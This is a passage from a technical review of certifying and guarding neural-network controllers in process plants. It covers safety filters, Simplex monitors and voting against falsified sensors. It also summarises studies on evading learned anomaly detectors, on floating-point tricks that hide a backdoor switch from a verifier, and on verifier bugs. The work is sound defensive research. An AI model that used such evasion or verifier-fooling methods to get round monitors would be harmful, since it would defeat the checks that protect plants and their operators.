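Most of the improvement came from switching to α,β-CROWN before any training. Training improved the result by a further factor of 1.52, of which changing the controller contributed a factor of 1.16. In a second experiment, where the actuator could be up to 25% stronger or weaker than commanded, the total improvement was a factor of 10, of which training contributed a factor of 1.35.

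In the first experiment, the disturbance pushes on the actuator with up to a tenth of its maximum torque, and the readings are exact. An engineer cannot simply convert a false reading into an equivalent push, because the controller has memory, so a false reading would also change its later commands. To cover false readings, the proof would need the reading error as an extra input.

### Copying a controller that tolerates copying errors

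Model predictive control plans within limits. Alsmeier and colleagues design a version that stays within them despite small errors in each command, up to a set bound, then train a network whose commands provably stay within that error bound. The guarantee therefore also applies to the network, without a separate closed-loop proof.

The small reactor shows why accuracy on the training data is not enough. Suppose a network learns to copy u = −0.6y from samples at 2.9 °C, 3.1 °C and every 0.2 °C on either side. The spiked controller matches all of these samples exactly, but its slope reaches 680 per degree, so a limit on slope excludes it. If the network's output can change by at most 1 per degree, its error halfway between two samples is at most (0.6 + 1) × 0.1 = 0.16, plus any error at the samples. A copying error of 0.16 raises the largest deviation under 2 °C reading errors from 2.4 to 2.72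 °C.

Alsmeier and colleagues' main example is a stirred-tank reactor in which two chemicals, A and B, react to form C, which turns into D. The state is the four concentrations, and each must stay between 0.05 and 0.45 mol/L. Every half minute, the controller sets the concentration of A in the feed to a value between 1.00 and 1.50 mol/L.

They allow the network's command to be wrong by up to ε = 0.05 mol/L, a tenth of the feed range. A command error changes the concentrations one step later by at most 0.05 times its size. This factor is a Lipschitz constant, the most that an output can change per unit of change in an input. The copying error therefore acts like a disturbance of at most 0.0025 mol/L per step, and they add 0.001 for other disturbances. A second Lipschitz constant, 1.11, limits how fast an existing deviation can grow. After n steps, the plant can differ from the plan by at most

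r_n = (1.11ⁿ − 1)/(1.11 − 1) × (0.05ε + 0.001)

The controller looks ten steps ahead and must keep each planned concentration at least r_n inside its limits:

| Steps ahead | r_n (mol/L) | Limits on the plan (mol/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.054 to 0.446 |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.072 to 0.428 |
| 9 | 0.050 | 0.100 to 0.400 |

Planned feed concentrations must also stay between 1.05 and 1.45 mol/L, so that the network's command remains within the real limits even when it is wrong by 0.05 mol/L.

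It remains to prove that the copying error never exceeds ε. At any state, the error is at most

(L_MPC + L_NN) × (distance to the nearest sample) + (largest error at a sample)

L_MPC and L_NN are the Lipschitz constants of the original controller and the network. Training rescales the network's weights to keep L_NN at or below 3.5. With L_MPC at 3.15 and 0.01 reserved for errors at the samples, every state must lie within 0.006 mol/L of a sample. This took 6,417,883 samples, each of which is the solution of a planning problem. At an average of 20.7 ms per problem, solving them all would take about 37 hours on one processor thread.

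The trained network has three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Alsmeier and colleagues ran it from 100 starting states for 160 steps each, and neither the network nor the original controller broke a limit. The largest copying error in these 16,000 steps was 0.00086 mol/L, about a sixtieth of the allowed error. On a laptop, the average time per command fell from 20.7 to 0.59 ms, and the longest from 86 to 1.9 ms.

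The certificate depends on an unproven value for L_MPC, which Alsmeier and colleagues estimated by measuring the original controller's slope at 10,000 states. A steeper slope between those states would invalidate the bound. The original controller's command can also jump where a different limit starts to restrict the plan, so the theorem requires a nearby sample on the same side of any such jump, which dense sampling alone does not ensure.

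### Leaving room for false readings

This certificate covers copying error and small disturbances to the process. The controller in the proof receives the true concentrations. If the readings are wrong by v, the network computes its command from x + v, and that command differs from the original controller's correct command by at most

ε_total = ε + L_NN × ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the Euclidean size of the error across the four readings. If the engineer designs the original controller to tolerate ε_total instead of ε, the guarantee extends to every false reading up to that size. The derivation uses the network's slope because training enforces it, whereas the original controller's slope is only an estimate.

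As built, the network has a little room already. Its largest error at a sample was 0.0014 mol/L rather than the reserved 0.01, and the difference covers reading errors of up to about 0.0025 mol/L. Larger errors require tighter limits:

| Largest reading error (mol/L) | ε_total (mol/L) | Feed range left for planning (of 0.50) | Concentration range left at step 9 (of 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
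| 0.01 | 0.085 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.03 | 0.155 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 0.057 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.02 |

At 0.057 mol/L, the controller has no freedom left to plan. The practical limit is lower, because the plan must also end in a small safe region around the set-point. Each redesign also changes the original controller, so the engineer must re-estimate L_MPC and generate new samples.

More data could offset part of this. To tolerate reading errors of 0.01 mol/L without tightening the limits further, the engineer would have to cut the copying error to 0.015. That requires samples about three times as close together in each of four dimensions, or roughly 480 million in all. A flatter network would help only a little, because its slope cannot be much smaller than that of the controller it copies. The original controller has a slope of about 3.15, compared with the network's 3.5, so it would also respond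 to the false readings, and most of this weakness comes from the control law rather than the copying.

An attacker who can overwrite a concentration reading could report 0.45 when the true value is 0.05. That error is seven times the largest in the table, and no choice of ε covers it.

### Repairing a controller that fails verification

Retraining a controller to fix one failure changes its behaviour everywhere and may introduce new failures. ReachECO, a method from Kresse and colleagues, changes only the commands that a failed safety proof shows to be dangerous. It works on controllers that divide the state space into a finite grid and give one fixed command in each cell. Gradient training can produce such a controller, which then runs as a circuit of small lookup tables.

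ReachECO computes the reachable states step by step until some of them could enter the unsafe set. It then looks for other commands that would avoid this. If there are none, the mistake happened earlier, so the method goes back a step and searches for a longer safe continuation. For example, if a car is already too close to an obstacle to brake in time, the repair has to make it brake sooner. Repairs for different failures may require different commands in the same cell, so a solver looks for one controller that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original. The verifier then checks the result, and the method returns either a certified controller or "unknown".

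Kresse and colleagues repaired or certified all nine controllers they tried:

| Task | Certified | Time | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 of 5 | 19 s on average | Mostly near the states where a collision becomes unavoidable |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 of 3 | 15 to 65 minutes | None, 5 cells and 3,309 cells |
| Car avoiding obstacles | 1 of 1 | 42 s | 39 cells |

The docking controller that needed 3,309 changes had failed in 24% of test runs from its starting region, yet the changes affected less than 0.001% of its cells. The car controller had passed all 1,000 test runs before it failed verification. Some of its repaired cells may correspond to rare dangers and others to false alarms from loose bounds. Retraining the cruise controllers against a safety formula, without a verifier, never produced a controller that passed every test. Retraining on failures found by a verifier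 led to certificates, but it required advance knowledge of the states from which a collision was unavoidable. Given the same information, ReachECO took 2 seconds instead of 25 and changed the controllers' behaviour much less.

Nine successes out of nine are encouraging, but even if the trials were independent, the true success rate could be as low as 72% at 95% confidence. These systems also have few state variables, and the readings are exact. A false reading could make the controller use a neighbouring cell's command and so bypass a repair. To cover reading errors, the verifier would have to follow the command of every cell that a false reading could select.

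(An engineer can also leave the network alone and add a filter that overrides dangerous commands during operation, which the next section covers.)

### What certification costs

Tighter limits make control more cautious. In the stirred-tank example, they remove a quarter of each concentration's allowed range by the ninth step of the plan, even with perfect readings. In Alsmeier and colleagues' second example, a drone that moves vertically, they remove 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the speed range by the end of a 30-step plan. A plant that is most profitable close to a limit would have to operate further from it.

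The guarantee may also cover only some of the states within the limits. Of 194,481 evenly spaced states in the stirred tank's permitted range, Alsmeier and colleagues kept 60,626, or 31%, as starting points from which the controller could guarantee safety. There may be no controller that could keep the tank safe from some of the others. A controller can also stabilize a plant from states outside the proved region, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) found in a simulation of a magnetically levitated iron ball. But the engineer can claim the guarantee only within the proved region, and if a disturbance pushes the plant outside it, the plant depends on the SIS.

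Most methods work best with small or specially structured networks. Li and colleagues note that mixed-integer methods suit only relatively shallow networks built from ReLUs or similar functions. In methods based on matrix inequalities, the matrix grows with every neuron and layer. Wang and colleagues reduce the computation for their learned observer by first training it at sampled states and imposing the matrix condition only in a final stage. But a simpler controller can perform nearly as well. Kresse and colleagues' three lookup-table controllers averaged rewards of 2.99 to 3.07 on the docking task before repair, compared with 3.10 for the standard neural controller, which has no such certificate.

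The amount of data required is the most serious limit on certified copying. The stirred tank required the equivalent of about 50 samples along each of its four dimensions. Covering the 41 measurements of the Tennessee Eastman process at the same density would require about 10⁷⁰ samples.

### Whether a conventional controller would do as well

Two of these methods need a conventional controller before they can produce a neural one. Ledesma Martin and Pauli begin with a linear quadratic regulator, and Alsmeier and colleagues with a complete robust predictive controller. An engineer could reasonably use the conventional controller and not build the neural one. The predictive controller kept the stirred tank within its limits in every run. Its slowest calculation took 86 ms, and a new command was due only every 30 seconds, so this reactor did not need the neural version's 35-fold speedup.

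Speed matters more for the drone, which needs a command every 50 ms. The predictive controller took 42 ms on average but up to 214 ms, so it would sometimes have missed its deadline, while the network never took more than 2 ms. The network for the stirred tank needs the same number of multiplications for every command, about 2,200. This should suit the small processors in field equipment, but it was not tested here because both examples ran on a laptop. For linear processes, engineers can instead compute the predictive controller's exact answers in advance and store them in a table, but the table can grow exponentially with the number of limits and the length of the plan.

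The other argument for a network is performance on strongly nonlinear processes, where a controller designed for a linear approximation gets worse as the plant moves away from its set-point. The evidence for a certified advantage is thin. In Junnarkar and colleagues' first experiment, retraining the controller enlarged the certified region by only 16% beyond what training the certificate had achieved. The ENEOS column is a stronger case for a learned controller because conventional control could not fully handle it, but the learned controller used there has no published certificate. A conventional controller is the better choice for a slow loop that it already handles well, because the engineer then has no copying error to bound.

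## Guarding the controller while it runs

A guard works while the plant runs, whereas certified training and repair change the network before installation. The guard checks the network's commands or the state of the process, and overrides the network when the process is in danger of exceeding its safe limits. The proof then concerns the guard, which is usually much simpler than the network.

Such a guard is part of the basic process control system. The safety-instrumented system (SIS) backs it up with its own sensors, and a good guard reduces the frequency of demands on the SIS.

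### A safety filter on the reactor

A safety filter compares each command with a rule and changes it only if the command breaks the rule. Suppose the engineer wants to keep the small reactor no more than 8 °C above its set-point, well short of the trip at 20 °C. The margin is then h(x) = 8 − x, and the filter enforces the control-barrier condition

h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(x), with γ between 0 and 1

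In words, one step may use up at most a share γ of the remaining margin, so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative. This is the run-time counterpart of the barrier functions that engineers use in offline proofs. With γ = 0.5, the condition on the reactor is

8 − (1.1x + u) ≥ 0.5 × (8 − x), which simplifies to u ≤ 4 − 0.6x

If the network's command exceeds this cap, the filter sends the cap value instead. The original controller outputs −0.6x, which is always 4 units below the cap, so the filter never changes it. At 3 °C, the spiked controller outputs full heating (5 units), and the filter cuts this to 2.2. The reactor then warms to 5.5 °C instead of 8.3 °C.

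This version assumes that the filter knows the true temperature. If the reading y can be wrong by up to e, the true temperature could be as high as y + e, and the condition has to hold there too:

u ≤ 4 − 0.6y − 0.6e

The last term is the extra margin for measurement error, which is 1.2 units for errors of 2 °C. This margin matters most for a network that always calls for maximum heat. If readings were 2 °C too low, the system would settle at 10.4 °C with the simple filter and at 8 °C with the corrected one. The corrected filter also limits the planned attack on the spiked controller to a peak of about 6.5 °C, compared with 10.5 °C without a filter.

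The margin has a limit of its own. A matching condition keeps the reactor from getting more than 8 °C too cold:

u ≥ −4 − 0.6y + 0.6e

As e grows, the highest allowed command falls and the lowest rises until they meet at e ≈ 6.7 °C. With larger errors, no command satisfies both conditions, because the filter cannot distinguish a reactor that is too hot from one that is too cold.

### GUARDIAN: bounding the error at each step

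A fixed bound e has to cover the least reliable readings, so it limits performance unnecessarily when readings are much more reliable. This is especially a problem when a neural network estimates the state, because a small change to its input can greatly change the estimate in one situation and barely change it in another. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) recalculates the bound at every step.

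Their filter first runs a network verifier on the current observation. The verifier bounds the estimator's output over every observation within the attacker's reach, and the filter widens these bounds by the estimator's ordinary error. The result is a box X that must contain the true state. The filter then evaluates the network's command u against the worst case in the box:

Φ(u) = the smallest V(f(s, u, w)) over all states s in X and all disturbances w

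The value function V is computed in advance using Hamilton-Jacobi reachability and is zero or positive wherever some control can still keep the system safe. If Φ(u) is at least zero, the filter passes the command u. Otherwise, it replaces u with the command that maximizes Φ.

Rober and colleagues tested this in three simulations with no trip. In two of them the learned component was the state estimator, and the third used an exact formula instead. The first simulated the taxiing aircraft that Lin and colleagues had analysed offline, and let an attacker slightly alter every pixel of the camera images. The attack steered the aircraft off the runway unless the filter was running. With the filter, all 100,000 sampled trajectories consistent with the altered images also stayed on the runway. Each decision took about 0.03 seconds, and the aircraft needed one every 0.1 seconds.

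For a few metres of that run, the box extended past the runway's edge, so no command was safe for every state in it. The filter commanded a full turn away from the edge, which was the right command for every state in the box, including the true one.

In the second simulation, a vehicle measured its distance to four landmarks, and the attacker could falsify each distance by 0.05. A standard filter that treated the estimated position as correct let the vehicle leave its permitted square. GUARDIAN kept the vehicle inside in every run and was more conservative where the landmark layout made the estimate easier to distort.

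The third compared GUARDIAN with three barrier-function filters designed for measurement error. At an error of 0.1, two were more conservative than GUARDIAN and the other let the system cross the limit. At 0.2, one had no solution, like the reactor filter beyond 6.7 °C, and the other two guaranteed only that the system would stay within a region larger than the safe one.

The safety proof rests on two assumptions. Near the edge of the safe set, all the possible states must require a push in the same direction, and the box must be small enough for this to hold. The engineer can check the first assumption in advance, but the filter has to check the second as it runs. The proof also covers only one control input at a time, and like other Hamilton-Jacobi methods, this one can handle only a few state variables.

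### Handing control to a simpler controller

The Simplex scheme replaces the whole controller instead of correcting individual commands. A monitor watches the process, and a switch hands control to a verified fallback when the state gets too close to a limit. Engineers have to verify only the fallback and the switching rule, not the network. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) traces the scheme to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues on upgrading control software safely, and notes that later work extended it to neural controllers.

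The rule depends on three nested sets of states:

- The safe set contains every state within the limits.
- The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback can bring the process back without leaving the safe set.
- The trigger set contains the states in which the monitor leaves the network in control.

If the reactor's safe set ends at the trip limit of 20 °C, every safe temperature is recoverable, because full cooling takes the temperature from 20 to 17 °C in a minute. The monitor must still trigger before the temperature reaches 20 °C, because the network might command full heating just before the handover. A minute of full heating raises the temperature to 20 °C from (20 − 5)/1.1 ≈ 13.6 °C, so the trigger set must end there. If the handover takes a minute longer, the trigger set must end at 7.9 °C.

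Suppose that fouling has reduced the cooling capacity from 5 to 1.5 units. The reaction adds a tenth of the deviation each minute, so the fallback can no longer bring down a temperature above 15 °C. A monitor that switched at 17 °C would be too late, even though 17 °C is within the safe limits. Al-Eryani calls confusing the safe set with the recoverable set a common error. His simulation of a mobile network shows the same weakness when the readings are correct. When an attacker added real traffic, the fallback could handle two extra sessions per period but not five, although the monitor switched correctly each time.

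A third arrangement, adapted from one suggested in TR 5469, combines voting, limiting logic and a backup. On the reactor, three separately trained networks could each compute a command, and the vote would pass on the middle value. The vote removes the spike if only one network has it, but it would not help with three copies of the same network, because all three would have the spike. The limiting logic then keeps the chosen command within 1 unit of the conventional rule, −0.6y. A backup running that rule takes over if the networks disagree too much or one stops responding.

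The limiting logic alone gives a certificate. Whatever the networks do, the loop is

x_next = 0.5x − 0.6d + s, with s between −1 and 1

With reading errors of up to 2 °C, the reactor never moves more than 4.4 °C from its set-point. The proof doesn't rely on analysing any network, so it still holds after retraining. The tradeoff is that the networks have only 1 unit of heating or cooling with which to improve on the conventional rule. The rule-based limits on the ENEOS controller are a related measure in a working plant.

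### When the guard reads false sensors

All these guards depend on sensor readings. If an attacker replaces the reactor's only temperature reading with −10 °C, the network commands full heating. The filter's cap for that reading is 8.8 units, so the command passes. The monitor detects no high temperature, the limiting logic allows the heating, and the backup would also command full heating.

Al-Eryani asks exactly when a Simplex monitor can withstand this. He writes about radio networks, where handsets send many of the measurements and an attacker can own handsets, but the mathematics applies to any process with a linear model:

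x_next = A x + B u

y = C x + a

Here x is a list of state variables, and each row of C describes one measurement channel. The attacker can add any values a to the measurements, but only on q channels, which stay the same throughout. The monitor is given q but not which channels are attacked.

The theorem concerns a monitor that interrupts the network only once the state has left the trigger set. With noiseless measurements and instant switching, this monitor keeps the process safe against every such attack if and only if the channels left after removing any 2q still determine the safety-relevant quantity. To determine that quantity, the monitor may combine readings from several steps with the model.

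The result builds on secure state estimation. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi proved in 2014 that an observer can reconstruct the full state despite q corrupted sensors if and only if the state remains observable after any 2q sensors are removed. Al-Eryani applies this to run-time guards and weakens the requirement, because a monitor needs only the quantity that the limit concerns. In his simulated six-cell network, a monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel if it had to track every cell, two if it tracked a single cell's load, and three if it tracked the total load. If a reactor's trip limit concerns only temperature, it doesn't matter whether an attacker can hide a concentration.

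### Two histories with the same readings

The condition is sufficient because, when it holds, the monitor can compute the safety-relevant quantity exactly despite the false channels, so it switches at the right moment.

Conversely, suppose the condition fails. Then there are a safe history and an unsafe history of the process whose true readings differ on at most 2q channels. In the unsafe history, the attacker makes half of those channels show the safe values, while the other half still show the unsafe values. The monitor cannot distinguish an unsafe process with false readings on the first half from a safe process with false readings on the second half, because each case requires at most q false channels.

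The reactor with two temperature transmitters is the smallest example, with q = 1. It starts 1 °C above its set-point, and the attacker holds transmitter 1 at zero. The controller uses transmitter 1, so it does nothing.

| Minute | Transmitter 1 | Transmitter 2 | Temperature if transmitter 1 is false | Temperature if transmitter 2 is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 °C | 0 °C |
| 16 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 °C | 0 °C |
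| 32 | 0 | 21.1 | 21.1 °C | 0 °C |

Both explanations fit the model exactly, since an undisturbed deviation grows by 10% a minute and a reactor at its set-point stays there. More computing power or a better-trained detector would not help, because the readings are identical in both cases and so must lead to the same decision. The monitor must either switch and sometimes interrupt a healthy plant, or wait and sometimes miss a runaway.

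The argument also requires that the process can reach the unsafe state. The reactor reaches it by itself. In some of Al-Eryani's simulated networks with few actuators, the hidden state existed but nothing could drive the process into it.

### Two-out-of-three voting

The test involves removing any set of twice as many transmitters as are false and checking that the rest still measure the temperature. With three transmitters on the same temperature and one of them false, the monitor passes, because one transmitter remains after any two are removed. If two are false, it fails, because four would have to be removed. For example, if the true temperature is 18 °C and two transmitters read 2 °C, a majority vote gives 2 °C.

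Suppose a voting rule makes a guard or trip act when at least M of N transmitters read high. An attacker then needs N − M + 1 false low readings to block a real trip, or M false high readings to cause a needless one.

| Voting rule | False readings that block a real trip | False readings that cause a needless trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 out of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 out of 2 | 1 | 2 |
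| 1 out of 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 out of 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 out of 5 | 3 | 3 |

The two numbers add up to N + 1, so changing M only exchanges one kind of protection for the other. To withstand q false readings of either kind, both numbers must exceed q, which requires at least 2q + 1 transmitters. If a missed trip could burst a vessel and a needless one would stop production for a day, an engineer may reasonably prefer 1 out of 3.

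Voting also helps the controller. If two of three transmitters are within 2 °C of the true temperature, the median of the three readings is too, whatever the third transmitter reads. An attack on one transmitter, however large, therefore causes an error of at most 2 °C in the voted value, so the original controller's 2.4 °C certificate applies again.

The count is the number of transmitters that fail together, not the number of attacks. Tu and colleagues shifted the readings of two thermocouples with one radio signal, so the count in that case is two.

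### Noise, trusted channels and needless handovers

Real readings always have some noise, so the exact theorem no longer applies. Al-Eryani proposes a monitor that considers every state consistent with the readings and switches if any of them is beyond the trigger. Provided that the noise stays within its assumed bound and no more than q channels are false, this monitor never misses a dangerous state. False readings can only cost availability, by making it switch when it need not. It leaves the network in control up to a level τ₀ if and only if

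margin ≥ 2 × (noise bound) / (τ − τ₀)

where τ is the trigger level. The margin measures how strongly a change in the safety-relevant quantity shows up in the readings that remain after the removal of 2q channels.

For three temperature transmitters and one false reading, the margin is 1, because one transmitter remains and its reading changes by one degree for each degree of reactor temperature. With a noise bound of 2 °C and a trigger at 13.6 °C, τ₀ is 9.6 °C. An attacker can therefore force a needless handover only when the reactor is already more than 9.6 °C above its set-point, and in normal operation it stays within 2.4 °C. With two false readings, the margin is zero. The monitor then has to switch whenever any one transmitter reads high (1-out-of-3 voting), so the attacker can force the fallback at will.

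Al-Eryani simulated an attack on more channels than the system could tolerate and compared several monitors on a model whose safe limit was 1. A monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation never switched, and the state reached 52.9. Another switched at the first ambiguity, at step 5. The monitor that accounted for every explanation switched at step 13 and kept the state's peak at 0.58. The simulation included no trip and modeled the learned controller abstractly, as able to issue any command within its limits.

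A better way to raise the number of tolerable false channels is to add channels the attacker cannot influence. If these trusted channels alone determine the safety-relevant quantity, every other channel can be false at once. In the six-cell network, which had six forgeable channels, two trusted counters left the tolerance at one false channel, and a third raised it to all six. For the reactor, a single trusted temperature transmitter would be enough.

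A trusted transmitter needs shielding and filtering as well as a separate connection, because authentication does not stop radio interference with the sensor's signal. A diverse measurement, such as the vessel's pressure or the heat that the cooling water carries away, can serve as an extra channel if a model links it to temperature.

The theorem also depends on an accurate model. Al-Eryani fitted a model to simulated data with an error of only 0.14%, and the exact test then indicated that the system could tolerate three false channels when it could tolerate only one. Small fitting errors make hidden states look faintly visible, but their apparent signal is far below the level of real noise. An engineer should therefore compare the margin with the plant's noise instead of relying on a yes-or-no test. The theorem also requires that the process be close to linear and that the attacker use the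 same set of channels throughout the attack.

### Learned detectors and how attackers evade them

Many researchers propose a learned anomaly detector as the monitor. It learns how readings normally relate and raises an alarm when current readings do not fit. The following studies attacked such detectors, but none modelled a trip. Most of the data came from two scaled-down water plants in Singapore, SWaT for treatment and WADI for distribution.

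An attacker can often evade an anomaly detector by altering only a few sensor readings. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) attacked a detector that compresses all the readings and tries to reconstruct them. Altering 4 of the 82 sensors in recorded WADI data reduced the share of time steps under attack that it flagged from 68% to 12%. In *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019) hid 23 of the 24 attacks that a forecasting network had detected in SWaT recordings by changing an average of 2.87 of its 12 inputs. When the detector also monitored pumps and valves, they hid 27 of 29 attacks by changing an average of 3.74 of 26 inputs.

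An attacker does not need such detailed knowledge of the detector. Erba and colleagues also trained a substitute network on normal readings alone, and it produced each set of false readings in about 5 milliseconds. They then tried both attacks live on the WADI testbed. The detector had caught four of five manipulations of the plant's actuators, but it caught none when the attacks falsified the readings from all the sensors.

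The best-known figures come from *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2021). Changing sensor values by 10% and altering the recorded states of pumps and valves cut a detector's accuracy from 89.4% to 28.8% on SWaT data and from 71.4% to 32.2% on WADI data. On SWaT, the damage was mainly false alarms. The detector still flagged 84% of attack data, down from 86%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 96% to 12%. Changing only the sensor values, by 1%, hid more of the attack data, reducing the flagged share to 53%.

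False alarms are harmful too, because operators learn to ignore alarms. If an engineer connected this detector to a trip, the attacker could shut the plant down repeatedly by triggering false alarms, without operating any valves.

The latest benchmark, *FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, June 2026), found the weakness in almost all of the 14 detectors it tested, which ranged from decision trees to deep networks. The tests used SWaT recordings and a simulated water network. The attacker could change only sensor readings, had to keep them within valid ranges, and learned about the detector by watching for alarms. Accuracy was between 67% and 99.7% without an attack, but fell below 5% under attack for nine of the 14. The most resistant detector kept 67%, possibly because it smooths the readings before passing them to its network. Of two detectors trained on altered data, one fell to zero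 and the other to 26%.

Adding a second detector may not help much. In three of the four pairs that Ghosh and colleagues tried, readings designed to fool one detector also fooled the other 74% to 96% of the time. In the fourth pair, where one detector examined sequences of readings and the other examined single moments, the rate was only 12%. Their attacker could test readings against a detector repeatedly, which a real intruder might not be able to do. Erba and colleagues rule out repeated trials against a live detector because each failed trial could raise the alarm.

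### What physics denies the attacker

The same experiments show that evasion is harder when an attacker can falsify only some of the readings. The readings in a plant depend on each other, so the false ones have to stay consistent with the rest. In Erba and colleagues' simulated network, replaying old readings on every sensor hid all the attacks, but replaying them on fewer than about 95% of the sensors raised more alarms than if the attacker had done nothing to hide the attack. In Zizzo and colleagues' tests, replay needed control of more than ten inputs on average, compared with fewer than four for their optimized attack.

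Simple rules also work well. SWaT has 23, including one that requires the inlet valve to be open within 12 seconds of a tank's level falling to 500 mm. These rules caught 88% of the altered data in Jia and colleagues' first attack. The researchers got past the rules only by searching for combinations of pump and valve states that violated none of them, and the detector's accuracy was then 39.6%. To run the search, they needed to know whether each attempt had passed. They also changed the reported states of actuators, which would be harder if the feedback from valves and pumps were wired separately.

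The most useful restriction is to make the attacker mislead the controller and fool the detector with the same readings. An engineer can impose it by feeding the detector the same signals as the controller and adding trusted channels that only the detector reads. Zizzo and colleagues let the attacker send false readings to the detector alone, while the controller received other values. They describe earlier work under the stricter condition, in which researchers with full knowledge of the detector and the plant's future states found no effective attack. The restriction does not rule out every attack, since the alarm-evading attack on the small reactor misleads the controller and fools the detector together, though it works more slowly than a freely forged reading.

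Al-Eryani's two-history attack assumes perfect knowledge of the process, so errors in the attacker's model can expose it. With a 1% model error, the attack left detectable traces on honest channels in 92% of random trials. With a 0.5% error, it did so in 76%.

These results support using a learned detector as an additional trigger for switching to a conventional fallback controller, alongside a voted temperature and fixed limits. A false alarm then makes the plant somewhat less efficient, and an attack that evades the detector leaves the plant no worse off than it would be without one. The results do not justify letting a detector decide a trip by itself, or removing a transmitter because a detector seems to make it redundant.

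## Checking that the installed controller is the one that was proven

The certificates described so far apply to a controller written as a formula, but a plant runs the controller as a program on a particular processor. That processor gets its readings through cables and filters and sends its commands to valves that wear. A correct proof may therefore not describe the plant, so the engineer has to check each point where the plant can differ from the formula.

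On the small reactor, many of these differences can be summarized by r, the largest difference between the installed controller's command and the command in the proof. Reading errors of up to 2 °C can then move the temperature by at most 2.4 + 2r °C. The engineer has to find r and detect any later increase.

### Rounding and the order of arithmetic

A computer keeps a limited number of digits, about 16 in the common double-precision format, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of its terms. For example, 10¹⁷ + 1 − 10¹⁷ is exactly 1, but a computer working from left to right in double precision gets 0 because the first addition rounds the 1 away. Many verifiers treat the network as if it used exact arithmetic, and they also round in their own calculations.

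In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether floating-point error can break a proof. They trained two image classifiers by ordinary adversarial training and took 64 images that a complete verifier, MIPVerify, had certified. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify it, then searched for a slightly altered version that the real program misclassified. They repeated the search for five standard ways of running the network and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. One fast graphics-processor method failed on 32 of its 64 images, while the others failed on 8 to 18. The networks had not been altered to make the attack easier, but the images were far from typical because the search tuned their brightness to about one part in ten million.

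The looser verifier CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original handwritten digits but none of the dimmed ones, so its looseness happened to prevent false certifications. Jia and Rinard could get a false certification from it only with a network they had built for the purpose.

Ordinary rounding poses little risk to a controller with a comfortable margin. If a neuron adds 41 products, each no larger than 50 in magnitude, 32-bit arithmetic can shift the total by at most about 0.005, regardless of the order of addition. If that total were the reactor's command, the bound would rise by 0.01 °C. But a later weight of 680, like those in the spike, would turn the same error into 3.4 units. For this reason, Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary safety margin guarantees nothing. The engineer should calculate the rounding error for the actual network and processor, rounding every lower limit down and every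 upper limit up.

Someone who designs the network can do much more damage. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used the 10¹⁷ trick to hide a switch in a digit classifier. Slightly brightening one corner pixel made the network give wrong answers. MIPVerify reported that an attacker could cause errors on 4.38% of test images, when the true figure was 100%. Researchers have also built networks that behave maliciously only in one deployment environment. These networks can mislead even verifiers that are sound for the exact mathematical network.

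Zombori and colleagues defend against this attack by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion. This left accuracy at 98.11% but upset the exact cancellation on which the switch relied. About half the time, the change disables the switch permanently. In one case where the switch still worked, the verifier detected it on 98.3% of test images. An engineer who receives a trained network from a supplier could easily repeat this check several times, though other numerical attacks may survive it.

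### Quantization for small controllers

Small processors often use quantization, storing weights and signals as whole multiples of a fixed step. Jia and Rinard recommend quantization to make verification exact. If all weights are multiples of one step and all signals are multiples of another, every correct sum is a multiple of the two steps' product. When that product is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the correct sum on any processor.

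The engineer then has to verify the quantized network, because it is a different controller. If the installer rounds the reactor's stored gain of 0.6 to the nearest quarter, the gain becomes 0.5 and the largest deviation rises from 2.4 to 2.5 °C. Rounding the command to the nearest quarter as well raises the bound on the deviation to 2.8 °C.

Quantization can also remove or enlarge a flaw. The spike has thresholds at 2.99, 3 and 3.01 °C. Rounding them to the nearest sixteenth makes all three equal to 3, and the spike disappears. If they are rounded to the nearest sixty-fourth instead, the outer two move apart and the spike grows from 6.8 to 10.6 units.

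### When the verifier has a bug

Verifiers are large programs with their own bugs. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the tool Marabou returned proofs for 100% of one set of questions in the 2023 verification competition. The organizers later found these results unsound because of problems with an external solver. No other entrant had found a counterexample to any of the questions, so comparing answers could not show whether the proofs were sound.

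Zhou and colleagues therefore trained 26 networks to contain 206 known failures and to resist the gradient attacks that verifiers try first. Any verifier that reports a proof that one of these networks is safe must have a bug. Zhou and colleagues found bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Several proofs described earlier rely on α,β-CROWN, though these bugs do not show that any of those proofs is wrong. The bugs are a good reason to run the 26 networks through the exact version of the verifier that produced a plant's certificate.

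In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) built networks that are robust by construction. Testing popular verifiers on these networks exposed several problems with numerical tolerances and an implementation bug. They note that the competition settles disagreements over tolerances by majority vote. Such a vote would be weak evidence for a plant, because several tools can share an error.

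All these studies used classifiers, with no control loop and no trip:

| Study | Size of the effect | How it arose |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and Rinard, MIPVerify | 82 of 320 cases | Ordinary networks, specially chosen images |
| Jia and Rinard, CROWN | All five ways of running the network | Constructed network |
| Zombori and colleagues | 4.38% reported, 100% true | Constructed network |
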